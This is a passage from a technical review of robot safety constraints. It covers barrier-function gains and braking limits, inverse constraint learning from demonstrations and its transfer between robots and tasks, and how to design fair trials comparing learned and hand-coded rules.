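$$b \ \ge\ (\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,v - \gamma_1\gamma_2\, d, \qquad \text{starting from a state with } v \le \gamma_1 d$$

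The gain $\gamma_1$ sets the speed limit at each distance. At 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away. The gain $\gamma_2$ determines how early braking begins. For a robot approaching at a steady 2 m/s with $\gamma_1$ at 1, braking begins at 4 m if $\gamma_2$ is 1 and at 2.5 m if $\gamma_2$ is 4.

The brakes have to work hardest at the edge of the permitted region, where $v = \gamma_1 d$. A robot can find itself there without warning if someone steps out of a doorway. Putting that value into the condition leaves $b \ge \gamma_1 v$, so at 2 m/s with a gain of 1, every robot has to brake at 2 m/s², whatever its brakes can do:

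| Robot at 2 m/s | Full braking | Needs to stop | Closest distance permitted | Braking required there | Highest gain it can obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light robot | 5 m/s² | 0.4 m | 2 m | 2 m/s² | 2.5 per s |
| Corridor robot | 2 m/s² | 1 m | 2 m | 2 m/s² | 1 per s |
| Loaded cart | 0.8 m/s² | 2.5 m | 2 m | 2 m/s² | 0.4 per s |

The light robot stays five times further away than it needs to. The loaded cart cannot follow the rule, and from 2 m away it will hit the person at about 0.9 m/s even with full braking. Both could use the same form of rule with a different gain. But it isn't obvious that "1 per second" depends on the brakes, so an engineer can easily reuse it on a new vehicle without checking it.

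Even with the best gain, the rule requires more distance than the robot needs to stop. At top speed, it keeps each of these robots at least twice its stopping distance away. This ratio grows as the robot slows, because the minimum distance the rule allows is proportional to speed, while the stopping distance is proportional to speed squared. At 0.5 m/s, the corridor robot must stay 0.5 m away, although it could stop in about 6 cm.

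Moon and colleagues leave out braking limits for simplicity and use a $\gamma_1$ of 4.5 per second. On the corridor robot at 2 m/s, that gain could require braking at 9 m/s². *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* explains why real designs can't ignore braking limits. According to the 2026 review, if braking is bounded and speed is unlimited, no barrier can keep the distance positive from every state. The designer has to cap the speed at $\sqrt{2ad}$ or lower, which is the stopping-distance rule solved for speed.

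A designer can test for this before a move. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the original gains, at one permitted state, require an acceleration of 2.6 from an actuator that can deliver only 2. Redesigning the gain restored a region in which the filter always has a valid command. For a different kind of barrier, *SC3BF* (2026) derives a formula for a gain that sets a constraint the robot can always meet, so an engineer can recompute the gain for a new vehicle without a search. The formula is conservative because it assumes that two separate worst cases happen together. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds a barrier from the ISO separation rule and uses an automatic search to choose controller settings, including the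 gain. An engineer has to repeat this kind of search for a robot with different brakes.

### How rules fail after a move

A safety formula can fail because the sensor misses an object or because the clearance check ignores one. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports a failure of the second kind. An earlier check looked only at the obstacle points nearest the vehicle's centre, so at a corner it missed the second wall and found clearance for a vehicle whose body was already inside a wall. This error would not show up in a straight corridor but would appear at the first site with tight corners.

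Engineers often add an allowance for poor sensing. The household robot in *AnyUser* (2026) includes 0.10 m in its stopping distance for depth errors and missed readings around shiny or dark surfaces. At the robot's speed of 0.3 m/s, this margin covers a delay of a third of a second, which helps if the camera detects a glass door late but not if it never detects the door.

Rules that depend on recognising people may also fail where people dress differently. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose shorter distances for machines than for humans, using thermal cameras to tell them apart, but they observe that clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. If staff at a new site wear full protective suits, such a system might mistake a person for a machine and let the robot come too close.

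Stale constants, like the wrong friction coefficients that made Sahin's racing-car filters fail, are easier to find because engineers can measure them. The distance at which a robot must sense a neighbour for a keep-out rule to take effect in time can vary widely even within one team. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) calculates that a drone with a hazardous payload needs 3.82 m and a ground carrier with one needs 4.61 m, or 5.31 m if it measures from its own position instead of the payload's. A heavy drone at 2 m/s would need more than 7 m. A sensor with a 5 m range would therefore be too short to keep some of the team safe.

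Measurement will not reveal a hazard that nobody listed. ISO says that it cannot list every significant hazard because robot applications vary so much. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2011 edition of its standard named 10 kinds of task for a risk assessment to consider, while the 2025 edition names 22. The older edition had no method for assessing contact between people and robots, and its chapter on safety requirements did not mention cybersecurity, so an integrator could have followed all of it and still missed these risks.

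A rule can also create a hazard that its author did not list. Parma and colleagues compared two filters on a robot arm sharing space with a person. Both enforced the separation rule, but one let the arm swerve freely, while the other slowed the arm and limited how far it could stray from its planned path. In simulation, the arm deviated about 2.7 times as far on average with the first filter. Parma's team warns that a swerving arm could hit fixed equipment, a danger that would show up in tests only if the cell were crowded.

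Finally, two rules may be reasonable separately but leave the robot no command that satisfies both. Suppose the corridor robot has to keep 1 m from people and 1 m from walls. In a corridor 2 m wide, it can only drive along the centre line, so it cannot pass anyone. When it meets someone, it will stop and block the way, perhaps while people are trying to escape a fire.

The way an engineer writes a rule can cause a similar problem. *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) considers a vehicle between walls at $-1$ and $1$, with a single barrier, $1 - x^2$, for both. At the midpoint, the safety condition doesn't depend on the vehicle's command. So with both gains at 1, no command can satisfy the condition if the vehicle crosses the midpoint faster than about 0.7, even though it may have plenty of room to stop. Using a separate condition for each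 wall removes the problem.

When no command satisfies every condition, the designer needs a fallback. Parma and colleagues' system brakes the arm as hard as its motors allow. Stopping is a sensible default for an arm bolted to the ceiling, but the right fallback depends on the machine and on what has just happened. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Clearing the road after an incident is a good rule, but a car should stay still when a person may be caught under it. The taxi's perception software misclassified the situation, so the car followed the first rule and pulled over.

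### Rules with learned parts

Some engineers write the form of a rule by hand and set its numbers from data. To keep the side-by-side vehicles together, for example, the one in front stops when its partner is more than 3.0 m behind and resumes when the gap is below 2.2 m. These thresholds are the 99th and 90th percentiles of the gaps that human drivers kept while steering among cones. Other drivers on a busy street might produce quite different thresholds.

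Data can also shape a safety zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) tracks where operators stand, builds a heat map, proposes a new zone layout and calculates a safety distance for it. If the calculation still sets the minimum distance, an unrepresentative recording should slow work more than it reduces safety.

In 2022, two groups went further and put neural networks inside hand-written barriers. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, started from the observation that engineers can often find a barrier that is safe but too cautious. They kept that barrier, $\hat h$, and trained a network to estimate a correction:

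$$\tilde h(x) = \hat h(x) + \Delta \hat h(x)$$

In their simplest test, a simulated object must not exceed a speed of 3, and the hand-written barrier holds it to 2. The network learns to recover the range between 2 and 3. To get unsafe examples without causing accidents, the team regularly simulated what the current controller would do next. If the simulation ended in an unsafe state, they stored it as training data and let a slower planning controller take over. They could also penalise large corrections, so that the network wouldn't label everything safe.

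The method needs an accurate model of the robot, and Dai and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Correcting the rule also removes a safety margin that can matter at a new site. The range between 2 and 3 is wasted at the original site, but if the true limit at the new site is 2.5, only the cautious rule still holds there.

In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) learned only the barrier's gains, not the barrier itself. They first tuned the gains by hand for one obstacle layout, and the simulated robot took a short, smooth path. With the same gains in a second layout, it took a long detour, and they warn that fixed gains can also break the safety condition in a new environment. So they trained a network to choose suitable gains from the obstacles and the robot's starting state. Once trained, the network needs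 no adjustment for a new layout.

The network can never output a gain below the minimum that the safety proof requires, so a badly trained network would produce poor routes but keep the guarantee. In the corridor, the minimum for $\gamma_1$ is the initial speed divided by the initial distance, or 0.5 per second for a robot that detects a person 4 m away while driving at 2 m/s. But the proof assumes that the robot can carry out any command, however large. It sets a minimum for each gain but no maximum, and a robot with weak brakes also needs a maximum. The network has no information about the brakes or the floor, so it can adapt the gains to a new room but not to a wet floor.

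Later work has tried to reduce the tuning or learn more of the barrier. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a version that needs only one gain function, however many times the designer has to differentiate the barrier before the command appears. *Neural Barriers* (2026) combines learning with high-order barriers that adapt during operation. Bhave and Khound learn the whole barrier relative to a single obstacle, then apply it to every obstacle on a new map without retraining. Their proof covers the full map only if some command satisfies all the obstacle conditions at once. They assume such a command exists, so conflicting rules remain a problem even when the barrier is learned.

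## Learning constraints from demonstrations and reusing them

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from demonstrators' behaviour, whereas the hand-written rules considered so far began with an engineer naming a hazard. It treats an action as forbidden if it would have let the demonstrators finish sooner but they never took it. If ten operators all steer the long way round a parked hospital bed, there is probably a reason, even if none of them wrote it down. A constraint that captures that reason should be useful for other errands and perhaps for other robots.

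### A game between a learner and a constraint

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats constraint learning as a game. The method needs safe demonstrations and a reward function for each task, such as points for reaching the end of the corridor quickly. First, a simulated learner trains to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The algorithm then changes the constraint to penalise things the learner did that the demonstrators didn't. These two steps repeat.

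Write $J(\pi, f)$ for the expected total of a function $f$ over a run in which the robot follows policy $\pi$. In the notation of Qadri and colleagues, the learner for task $k$ solves

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi, r_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \hat c) \le \delta$$

where $r_k$ is the task's reward, $\hat c$ is the current constraint, which is high in forbidden states, and $\delta$ is a small allowance. After $n$ rounds on $K$ tasks, the new constraint is

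$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\,J(\pi_{k,i}, c) - J(\pi_k^{E}, c)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_{k,i}$ is the learner from round $i$ and $\pi_k^{E}$ is the demonstrator. The sum includes the learners from all earlier rounds, so the constraint keeps penalising their shortcuts.

Suppose the demonstrators slow down and steer around a person standing in the middle of the corridor. In the first round there is no constraint, and the learner drives straight into the person at 2 m/s. No demonstrator did that, so the algorithm penalises those states. In the second round the learner passes the person at full speed with 5 cm to spare, and the algorithm extends the penalty to those states for the same reason. Eventually the learner gains nothing by departing from the demonstrators' behaviour.

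Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, a learner trained with one of the constraints gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe or safer. This guarantee is weaker than finding the true constraint. If two candidate constraints differ only in states that no demonstrator visited, the demonstrations may not show which is right. This may not matter for a robot repeating the same task, but a robot with a new task may enter those states.

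The method can also infer a false constraint if the reward function leaves out something that influences the operators. If they keep to the left of the corridor because the lift is on that side, and the reward counts only speed, the method may classify the right side as dangerous.

### Why several tasks narrow the answer

With demonstrations of only one task, the easiest way to distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's is to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. If an operator only ever delivers linen to the third room, the demonstrations provide no evidence that it is safe to drive to the fifth. Demonstrations of other deliveries show where else the robot can safely drive, provided that the robot's dynamics and the safety constraint are the same for all of them.

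Kim and colleagues tested constraint learning on ten tasks with different goals, using a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, in a maze where it could walk through walls but received a penalty for doing so. A constraint learned from one task included walls that weren't in the maze and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them or taking their maximum didn't work either. A single network trained on the demonstrations from all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

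The paper gives two conditions under which a learned constraint also works for a task that nobody demonstrated. The geometric condition is enough to identify the constraint completely, but it requires as many distinct, optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves would need 400. No demonstrator may be a mixture of the others, and each must have been able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint.

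The statistical condition is easier to meet. It assumes that the old and new tasks are random draws from the same distribution, and it requires

$$K \ \ge\ O\!\left(\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal C|}{p}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

tasks, where $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of candidate constraints, $T$ is the length of a run, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $p$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, while doubling the number of candidates adds only a few. The learner's expected violation on a new task then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $(\bar\epsilon + 3\epsilon)T$, where $\bar\epsilon$ shrinks as the game goes on.

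The guarantee holds only on average over tasks, so a constraint could fail badly on a rare task, such as moving equipment during an evacuation, and still meet the bound. The guarantee also doesn't cover a wet floor or a different robot, because both change the dynamics.

### What safe demonstrations identify

Qadri and colleagues show that the game recovers the unsafe set of the demonstrator's robot. This set includes the failure set, the states in which harm has already happened, and every state from which that robot could no longer avoid harm.

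Their argument begins with a lemma. Let $F$ be the failure set, $U$ the unsafe set for the demonstrator's robot, and $P(\pi)$ any measure of how well a policy performs. Then

$$\arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ F} P(\pi) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ U} P(\pi)$$

Entering $U$ makes reaching $F$ unavoidable, so a policy that never reaches $F$ must also stay out of $U$. The converse holds because $U$ contains $F$. The two problems therefore have the same solutions. An operator who only cares about avoiding contact will produce the same demonstrations as one who cares about keeping a full stopping distance, and no algorithm can infer from the demonstrations alone which rule the operator was following.

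The lemma leaves open which of the two sets the game will return. To settle this, Qadri's team consider an idealised first round. The learner has no constraint and gets a bonus for acting randomly, so it visits every state with some probability. Let $\rho^{L}(s)$ be how often the learner visits state $s$ and $\rho^{E}(s)$ how often the demonstrator does. The function that best separates the two is

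$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho^{L}(s)}{\rho^{E}(s)}$$

In the unsafe set, $\rho^{E}$ is zero, so the penalty $\hat c$ is infinite. If the demonstrator sometimes visits every state outside that set, $\hat c$ is finite in all of them, and the states with infinite penalty are exactly the unsafe set.

The weak point is the condition "as long as the demonstrator sometimes goes there", because the proof needs demonstrations that cover every state outside the unsafe set. In the corridor, some operator would have to approach a person at 2 m/s until the robot was barely more than 1 m away. If operators always slow down before the robot is within 1.5 m, no demonstration shows it moving at 2 m/s between 1 m and 1.5 m, and the formula forbids those states too. With a perfect classifier, poor coverage makes the constraint too cautious. A real neural network has to extrapolate to states without demonstrations,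 so its constraint can be too cautious or too permissive there. Qadri and colleagues note that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and that demonstrations of several tasks help because together they cover more states.

They tested the result on two versions of a simulated car near a round obstacle. Both cars had a basic forward speed of 0.6. The controls could change the speed by up to 1.5 in the agile car and 0.7 in the sluggish one, and the same limits applied to turning. Disturbances could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance could push it, but the sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1. The agile car's true unsafe set was therefore nearly the same as the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was much larger.

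For each car, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations from simulated experts that knew where the obstacle was. They ran the game for five rounds and compared the result with an unsafe set computed from the car's dynamics. The learned regions resembled the computed ones, and the sluggish car's region was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to start and goal positions that left parts of the space uncovered. They suggest that earlier researchers missed the effect because work on inverse constraint learning often uses agile simulated robots, for which the unsafe set and the failure set almost coincide.

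### Moving the constraint to another robot

For example, two robots drive at 2 m/s towards a person standing still. The agile one brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 0.5 m to stop, and the sluggish one brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 1 m. If demonstrations on each robot cover everything outside its unsafe set, the learned boundaries at this speed are 0.5 m and 1 m from the person.

If the agile robot inherits the sluggish robot's constraint, it is safe but over-cautious. When moving at 2 m/s, it has to start braking at a distance of 1 m, although it could stop within 0.5 m. At 0.5 m, the constraint limits it to 1.4 m/s. In a crowded ward, this could add time to every delivery or leave the robot with no permitted route.

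The result of the opposite transfer depends on how the sluggish robot uses the constraint. If it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes and rejects any plan that enters the forbidden region, it brakes at 1 m, its own correct stopping distance. It rejects braking at 0.9 m because it would still be moving at 0.9 m/s when it was 0.1 m from the person, and would cross into the region there.

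Qadri and colleagues say that this kind of transfer, from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one, makes the sluggish robot avoid states in which it could have stayed safe. The corridor example does not show this, and their own assumptions seem to rule it out. They assume that the agile robot's unsafe set lies inside the sluggish robot's, so the sluggish robot must fail once it enters the agile robot's unsafe set. If it cannot avoid entering that set, it is already bound to fail. Planning under the inherited constraint therefore excludes only states that the sluggish robot had to avoid anyway.

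If the sluggish robot doesn't plan and simply brakes when it reaches the learned boundary, it starts braking at 0.5 m and hits the person at 1.4 m/s. This is a deduction from the stopping distances, because Qadri and colleagues analyse only robots that optimise their whole behaviour under the constraint.

| Demonstrator's robot stops in | New robot stops in | How the new robot uses the constraint | Starts braking at | Result |
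|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 m | Plans under it or brakes at the boundary | 1 m | Stops 0.5 m early |
| 0.5 m | 1 m | Plans under it | 1 m | Stops just in time |
| 0.5 m | 1 m | Brakes at the boundary | 0.5 m | Hits the person at 1.4 m/s |

The safe transfer in the second row requires an accurate figure for the new robot's brakes, which an engineer would also need to recompute a hand-written stopping distance. For this hazard, then, a learned constraint doesn't save the work of measuring the brakes.

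Qadri and colleagues derived these transfer cases mathematically and did not test them in experiments. They also assumed the two robots have the same state variables and differ only in how strongly they can act, so a constraint learned on a wheeled robot would need further translation before a walking robot could use it.

### Combining several robots

If each learned constraint includes the limitations of the robot it was learned on, using demonstrations from several robots might remove them. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint for each robot and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. They expect this intersection to approximate the failure set, but leave the experiment to future work.

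At 2 m/s, the agile corridor robot's constraint forbids distances below 0.5 m, and the other robot's forbids distances below 1 m. Both forbid anything below 0.5 m, so their intersection is the agile robot's constraint. Adding a third robot that needs 1.5 m doesn't change this. Whenever the unsafe sets are nested, as they are in the paper's own examples, the intersection equals the smallest set. It comes close to the failure set only if one robot is extremely agile, and then demonstrations on that robot alone would have been enough.

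Robots with different strengths would help more. Suppose a third robot takes 1 m to stop but can swerve around a person from 0.3 m away. In an open corridor, the intersection shrinks to 0.3 m. Beside a wall, where there is no room to swerve, it stays at 0.5 m. The combined constraint is still stricter than "don't touch people", but it is closer to that rule than any of the original constraints.

Intersection also makes the robot less likely to avoid safe states but more likely to enter dangerous ones, because it forbids a state only if every constraint does. Suppose three constraints make independent mistakes. If each wrongly permits 5% of contact states, the intersection permits about 14% of them. If each wrongly forbids 10% of safe states, the intersection forbids only 0.1%. Training one constraint on all the demonstrations together might avoid some of this problem, as it did for the ten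 tasks in the maze experiment by Kim and colleagues, but they used the same robot throughout.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea for rewards. It builds on earlier findings that a learned reward can transfer when demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Because such demonstrations are expensive, the method first cycles through the available dynamics and then picks those that will most reduce uncertainty. The paper proves that the resulting reward transfers to any dynamics, and the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments. This doesn't establish that learned constraints would transfer too, but a similar procedure could help a hospital choose which robot to use for its next demonstrations.

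Qadri and colleagues also suggest describing the situation in terms that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. In the corridor, an engineer might give the algorithm the distance to the person but not the speed. If operators sometimes drive the robot slowly to within 0.2 m of someone to hand over linen, the algorithm has to permit 0.2 m at every speed. The learned constraint is close to the failure set and could move between robots, but each new robot must plan its own braking. An early transfer experiment used a restricted description like this.

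### Early transfer experiments

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a constraint on the simulated Ant robot. The Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and a hidden rule barred it from going more than 3 units backward. The researchers then gave the learned constraint to an Ant with two legs disabled and to Point, a much simpler robot. Point earned reward for moving in a circle with a radius of 10 units, so the hidden rule blocked part of its path.

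Both new robots performed about as well as experts that knew the rule. With constraints learned by two simpler methods, the robots committed no violations after the transfer, but they earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. Anwar and colleagues conclude that those constraints forbade too much. One of the simpler methods had matched theirs on the original Ant, so its results there did not reveal the problem.

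The transfer was easier than a change of robot might suggest. The hidden rule was a fixed line in space, and for the move to Point the researchers retrained the constraint using only the Ant's horizontal position. This excluded the Ant's joint angles and speeds, which would not have applied to Point. The new robots also trained under the constraint before the test, so they could learn their own ways to stop before the line.

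Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, changed the task as well as the robot. They used a Point robot and a two-wheeled Car, and the tasks were reaching a goal and pushing a box to it. Their method draws boxes around the demonstrated values of speed, acceleration and distance to hazards, turns the region outside them into readable rules, and then discards rules that a reward-seeking learner rarely breaks. The table shows some of their results. A higher cost means that the robot broke the true safety requirement more.

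| Rules learned from | Rules used for | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaching a goal | Point reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car reaching a goal | Point reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point pushing a box | Point reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point pushing a box | Point pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point reaching a goal | Point pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The goal-reaching rules were too lenient for pushing and doubled the safety cost. With the pushing rules, which were too strict for reaching a goal, the robot became much safer but achieved almost nothing. Transferring rules to a different robot did less damage than transferring them to a different task, though the Car's rules still raised the Point's safety cost by nearly half. The Point's rules hardly changed the Car's safety cost but cut its reward from 15.1 to 4.9. This may be because they included limits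 on speed and acceleration, which may have reflected how the Point moved more than what was dangerous.

The pushing demonstrations were also poor, since even simulated experts that knew the true constraint earned little reward. Baert and colleagues warn that the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the learned rules.

The same paper includes a rare comparison between learned rules and a hand-written reward. On recorded traffic from German motorways, simulated cars trained with the learned rules left the road less and had fewer collisions than cars trained with the reward, which penalised both. However, the comparison did not test transfer, and a penalty in a reward is weaker than a hard rule. Because the learned rules were readable, Baert and colleagues could also spot one they call debatable, which discouraged cars from staying in the right-hand lane when the next lane was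 nearly empty.

### Separating the constraint from the task

The results for pushing and goal-reaching suggest that constraints can absorb parts of the task. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tried to remove those parts. They assume that a demonstrator's overall reward is the sum of a task reward and a penalty for breaking the constraint:

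$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{constraint}}$$

Their algorithm first estimates the overall reward. It then attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to the task reward and treats the remainder as the constraint. An engineer doesn't have to supply the task reward, but still chooses which features it may depend on, such as the distance to the goal. If the engineer leaves out a feature that the task depends on, part of the task can end up in the constraint.

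In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The algorithm learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and succeeded in up to 89.1% of 6,000 new set-ups with three kinds of object. Anwar and colleagues' method and two others performed similarly to one another when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. Jang's team argue that the constraints these three methods learned still contained parts of the original task. In a test on a real robot arm, their own method learned from 16 demonstrations with the bar, and the arm then carried a T-shaped object that was not in the demonstrations. The robot trained anew under the learned constraint, so this result also concerns planning rather than a boundary that only triggers a reaction.

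Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid inferring the task reward altogether. They describe each demonstrator by average totals over a run, such as time spent speeding, and assume that every safety limit applies to a weighted sum of those totals. If two demonstrators stay within all the limits, any mixture of them does too. The algorithm therefore permits a new policy only if its totals lie among the demonstrated ones:

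$$f(\pi) = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $f(\pi)$ is the list of totals for a policy and the $\pi_i$ are the demonstrators' policies. The condition applies to what happens during a run, not to the commands that produce it, so a robot with different dynamics can look for other commands that satisfy it. If the robot copied the demonstrators' commands instead, it could violate the condition.

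Lindner and colleagues learned constraints in simulated grids where each move had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, then tested them with the randomness removed. Their method stayed safe, but an idealised imitator broke the limits, although it had been just as safe when only the goals changed. At a simulated road junction, they learned constraints from left and right turns and tested them on driving straight ahead. They also learned constraints among very defensive drivers and tested them among very aggressive ones. The car stayed safe in both cases, but it sometimes waited at the junction because the algorithm found no permitted policy. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform consistently well. Kim and colleagues criticise the approach for relying on mixtures of old behaviour, which they expect to perform poorly on some new tasks.

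### What newer methods change

Several later methods address errors in the learned boundary. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that a learner's shortcut usually passes through many safe states and only a few unsafe ones. The method of Anwar and colleagues pushes all of these states towards an "unsafe" label, and can even forbid states that the demonstrators visited. Peng and Billard label a state unsafe only if it comes from a run with suspiciously high reward and is far enough from every demonstration. On a task with hidden speed limits, robots using their constraint broke the limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the older method.

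The learned constraint was still cautious. In a task with tall cylinders, one version covered 94% of the space that was truly forbidden, but more than half of the space it ruled out was safe. The user also has to choose what distance counts as "far enough", so the learned constraint still depends on a hand-set number. To test reuse, the researchers learned a constraint around four cups, then changed the start and goal positions without moving the cups. The robot still avoided the cups.

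Other work changes the kind of rule the algorithm can learn. A constraint on single states can express "never tilt the tray" but not "make contact before pushing". *ILCL* (2025) learns rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. Across its test tasks, the learned rules led to an average violation rate of 7.8% (standard deviation 8.7 points). *ILCL* also applies a stable-contact rule learned in simulation to a real robot placing a peg in a shallow hole, in new arrangements. The paper describes this real-world test as qualitative, so it shows that transfer is possible but doesn't measure how often it would fail.

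Yang and Sibai train barrier functions on inferred labels. These functions can filter a robot's actions at every step, but an engineer would have to fit a new one for a robot with weaker brakes.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) is another attempt to learn explicit constraints, with collision-avoidance examples for a quadcopter and a swimming robot. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not try to recover an explicit constraint. They object to methods that score a whole run by multiplying the estimated safety of each step. If a run has 1,000 steps and each scores 0.999, the product is only 0.37, so a run with no unsafe steps can look unsafe. Conversely, a large reward can make up for a few steps of doubtful safety.

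Their algorithm instead estimates the long-term value of each action, combining task reward with a penalty for unfamiliar states. It discourages estimates that rate any action in an unfamiliar state above the action taken in the nearest demonstrated state. This lets the robot learn to return to familiar states after a mistake. But the values combine safety with the reward for one task, so a robot given a new task would probably have to learn them again.

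## Designing the comparison

In some of the transfer experiments above, such as Anwar's and Jang's, the robot trained again under the learned constraint, so the new training may explain some of its safety. A fair comparison of learned and hand-coded constraints changes only the constraint. It also needs enough trials, in enough different places, to tell a real advantage from luck.

### From the claim to the trials

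Before any trial, the testers write down which version of the claim they are testing, which sites it covers, what counts as a violation and the smallest difference that would matter. Vague criteria leave room for bias. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the paper's authors counted the run as a failure and a third counted it as a success. The paper recommends that the person who designs the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else apply them, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to spot. Testers can also express a distance or force requirement as a formula and have a computer check it against the robot's log, which shows how far each run was from the limit as well as whether it passed.

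Both constraints then run on the same robot, with the same sensors, nominal controller and filter equation. If the hand-coded rule gets its distances from a laser scanner and the learned boundary gets them from a camera, the test partly compares the sensors.

Each team gets the same number of hours, buildings and trial runs for tuning. The hand-coding team may spend 40 hours measuring brakes and adjusting gains, while the learning team spends 40 hours driving the robot past people and fitting a boundary to the logs. Operators' hours count toward each team's total. The engineer should have enough time to write a competent rule, such as the stopping distance plus allowances.

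The testers then freeze both constraints, including thresholds, fallback behaviour and software versions. They also have to decide how much each team may adapt its constraint at a new site. If one team gets an hour, the other should too. It is best to test both constraints unchanged first, to measure how well they carry over, and again after the hour, to measure how much they improve with that amount of work.

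Finally, both constraints run from the same starts in the held-out conditions. *Rho* (2026) organises trials like these into blocks. Each block fixes the starting positions of the robot and the objects, and every system runs once from those positions before the next block begins. *Mulligan* (2026) adds blinding to a similar scheme, using 50 starts that were not used in data collection. The operator sees only an anonymous label for each system, the labels change at every start, and nobody learns which system each label stands for until the session ends.

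Running the two constraints on different days could bias the comparison. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy before and after a reorganisation of their lab. From the same four initial arrangements, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation and in none of 8 after it. If a rule had been tested before the reorganisation and a learned constraint after it, the rule would have looked far better for reasons unrelated to either.

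Encounters with people differ even when they start identically. A volunteer who has just seen the robot stop may walk past it more boldly the second time, so half of the volunteers should face the hand-coded rule first and the other half the learned constraint.

### Choosing the conditions

Testers can choose the held-out conditions in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
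|---|---|---|
| Random held-out environments | The average violation rate at sites of the same kind | Why a constraint failed |
| Leave one environment out | How results vary when only a few sites are available | Performance at a different kind of site |
| One factor changed at a time | Which change causes trouble | What happens when changes combine |
| Environments crossed with users | Whether trouble comes from the place, the person or the combination | Rare hazards, unless the test is very large |
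| Stress tests | Whether a constraint copes with a particular hazard | How often harm occurs in ordinary use |

Random environments don't have to be standardised. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators compare two policies at a time on varied tasks, without knowing which policy is which. The statistical model accounts for differences between conditions by assigning each trial a hidden level of difficulty. This works well for ranking policies, but evaluators' preferences don't measure how often either policy would cause a robot to hit someone.

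In a leave-one-environment-out test with five buildings, the teams build each constraint five times, each time leaving out one building, and then test it in that building. They can simply refit the learned constraint to data from the other four. But an engineer can't forget a building they have already tuned the hand-coded rule for, so each version of that rule needs a different engineer or a written tuning procedure that anyone can follow.

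Five buildings also provide weak evidence. Even if the learned constraint wins in all five, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 2/2^5 \approx 0.06$, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six buildings, winning in all of them gives $p \approx 0.03$. The same limit applies to a study with five robots, such as the leave-one-robot-out test by Tabbara and colleagues.

Changing one factor at a time can miss the worst cases. Suppose the violation rate is 1% with adults in a wide corridor, 2% with children in the wide corridor and 2% with adults in a narrow one. If the two effects simply added, the rate with children in the narrow corridor would be 3%, but it could be 12% because the robot has no room to swerve when a child runs out. Detecting this requires testing all four combinations.

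The same people have to visit several buildings so that testers can separate the effects of the environment from those of the user. If each building supplies its own volunteers, testers can't tell whether a building is dangerous or its volunteers are unusually bold.

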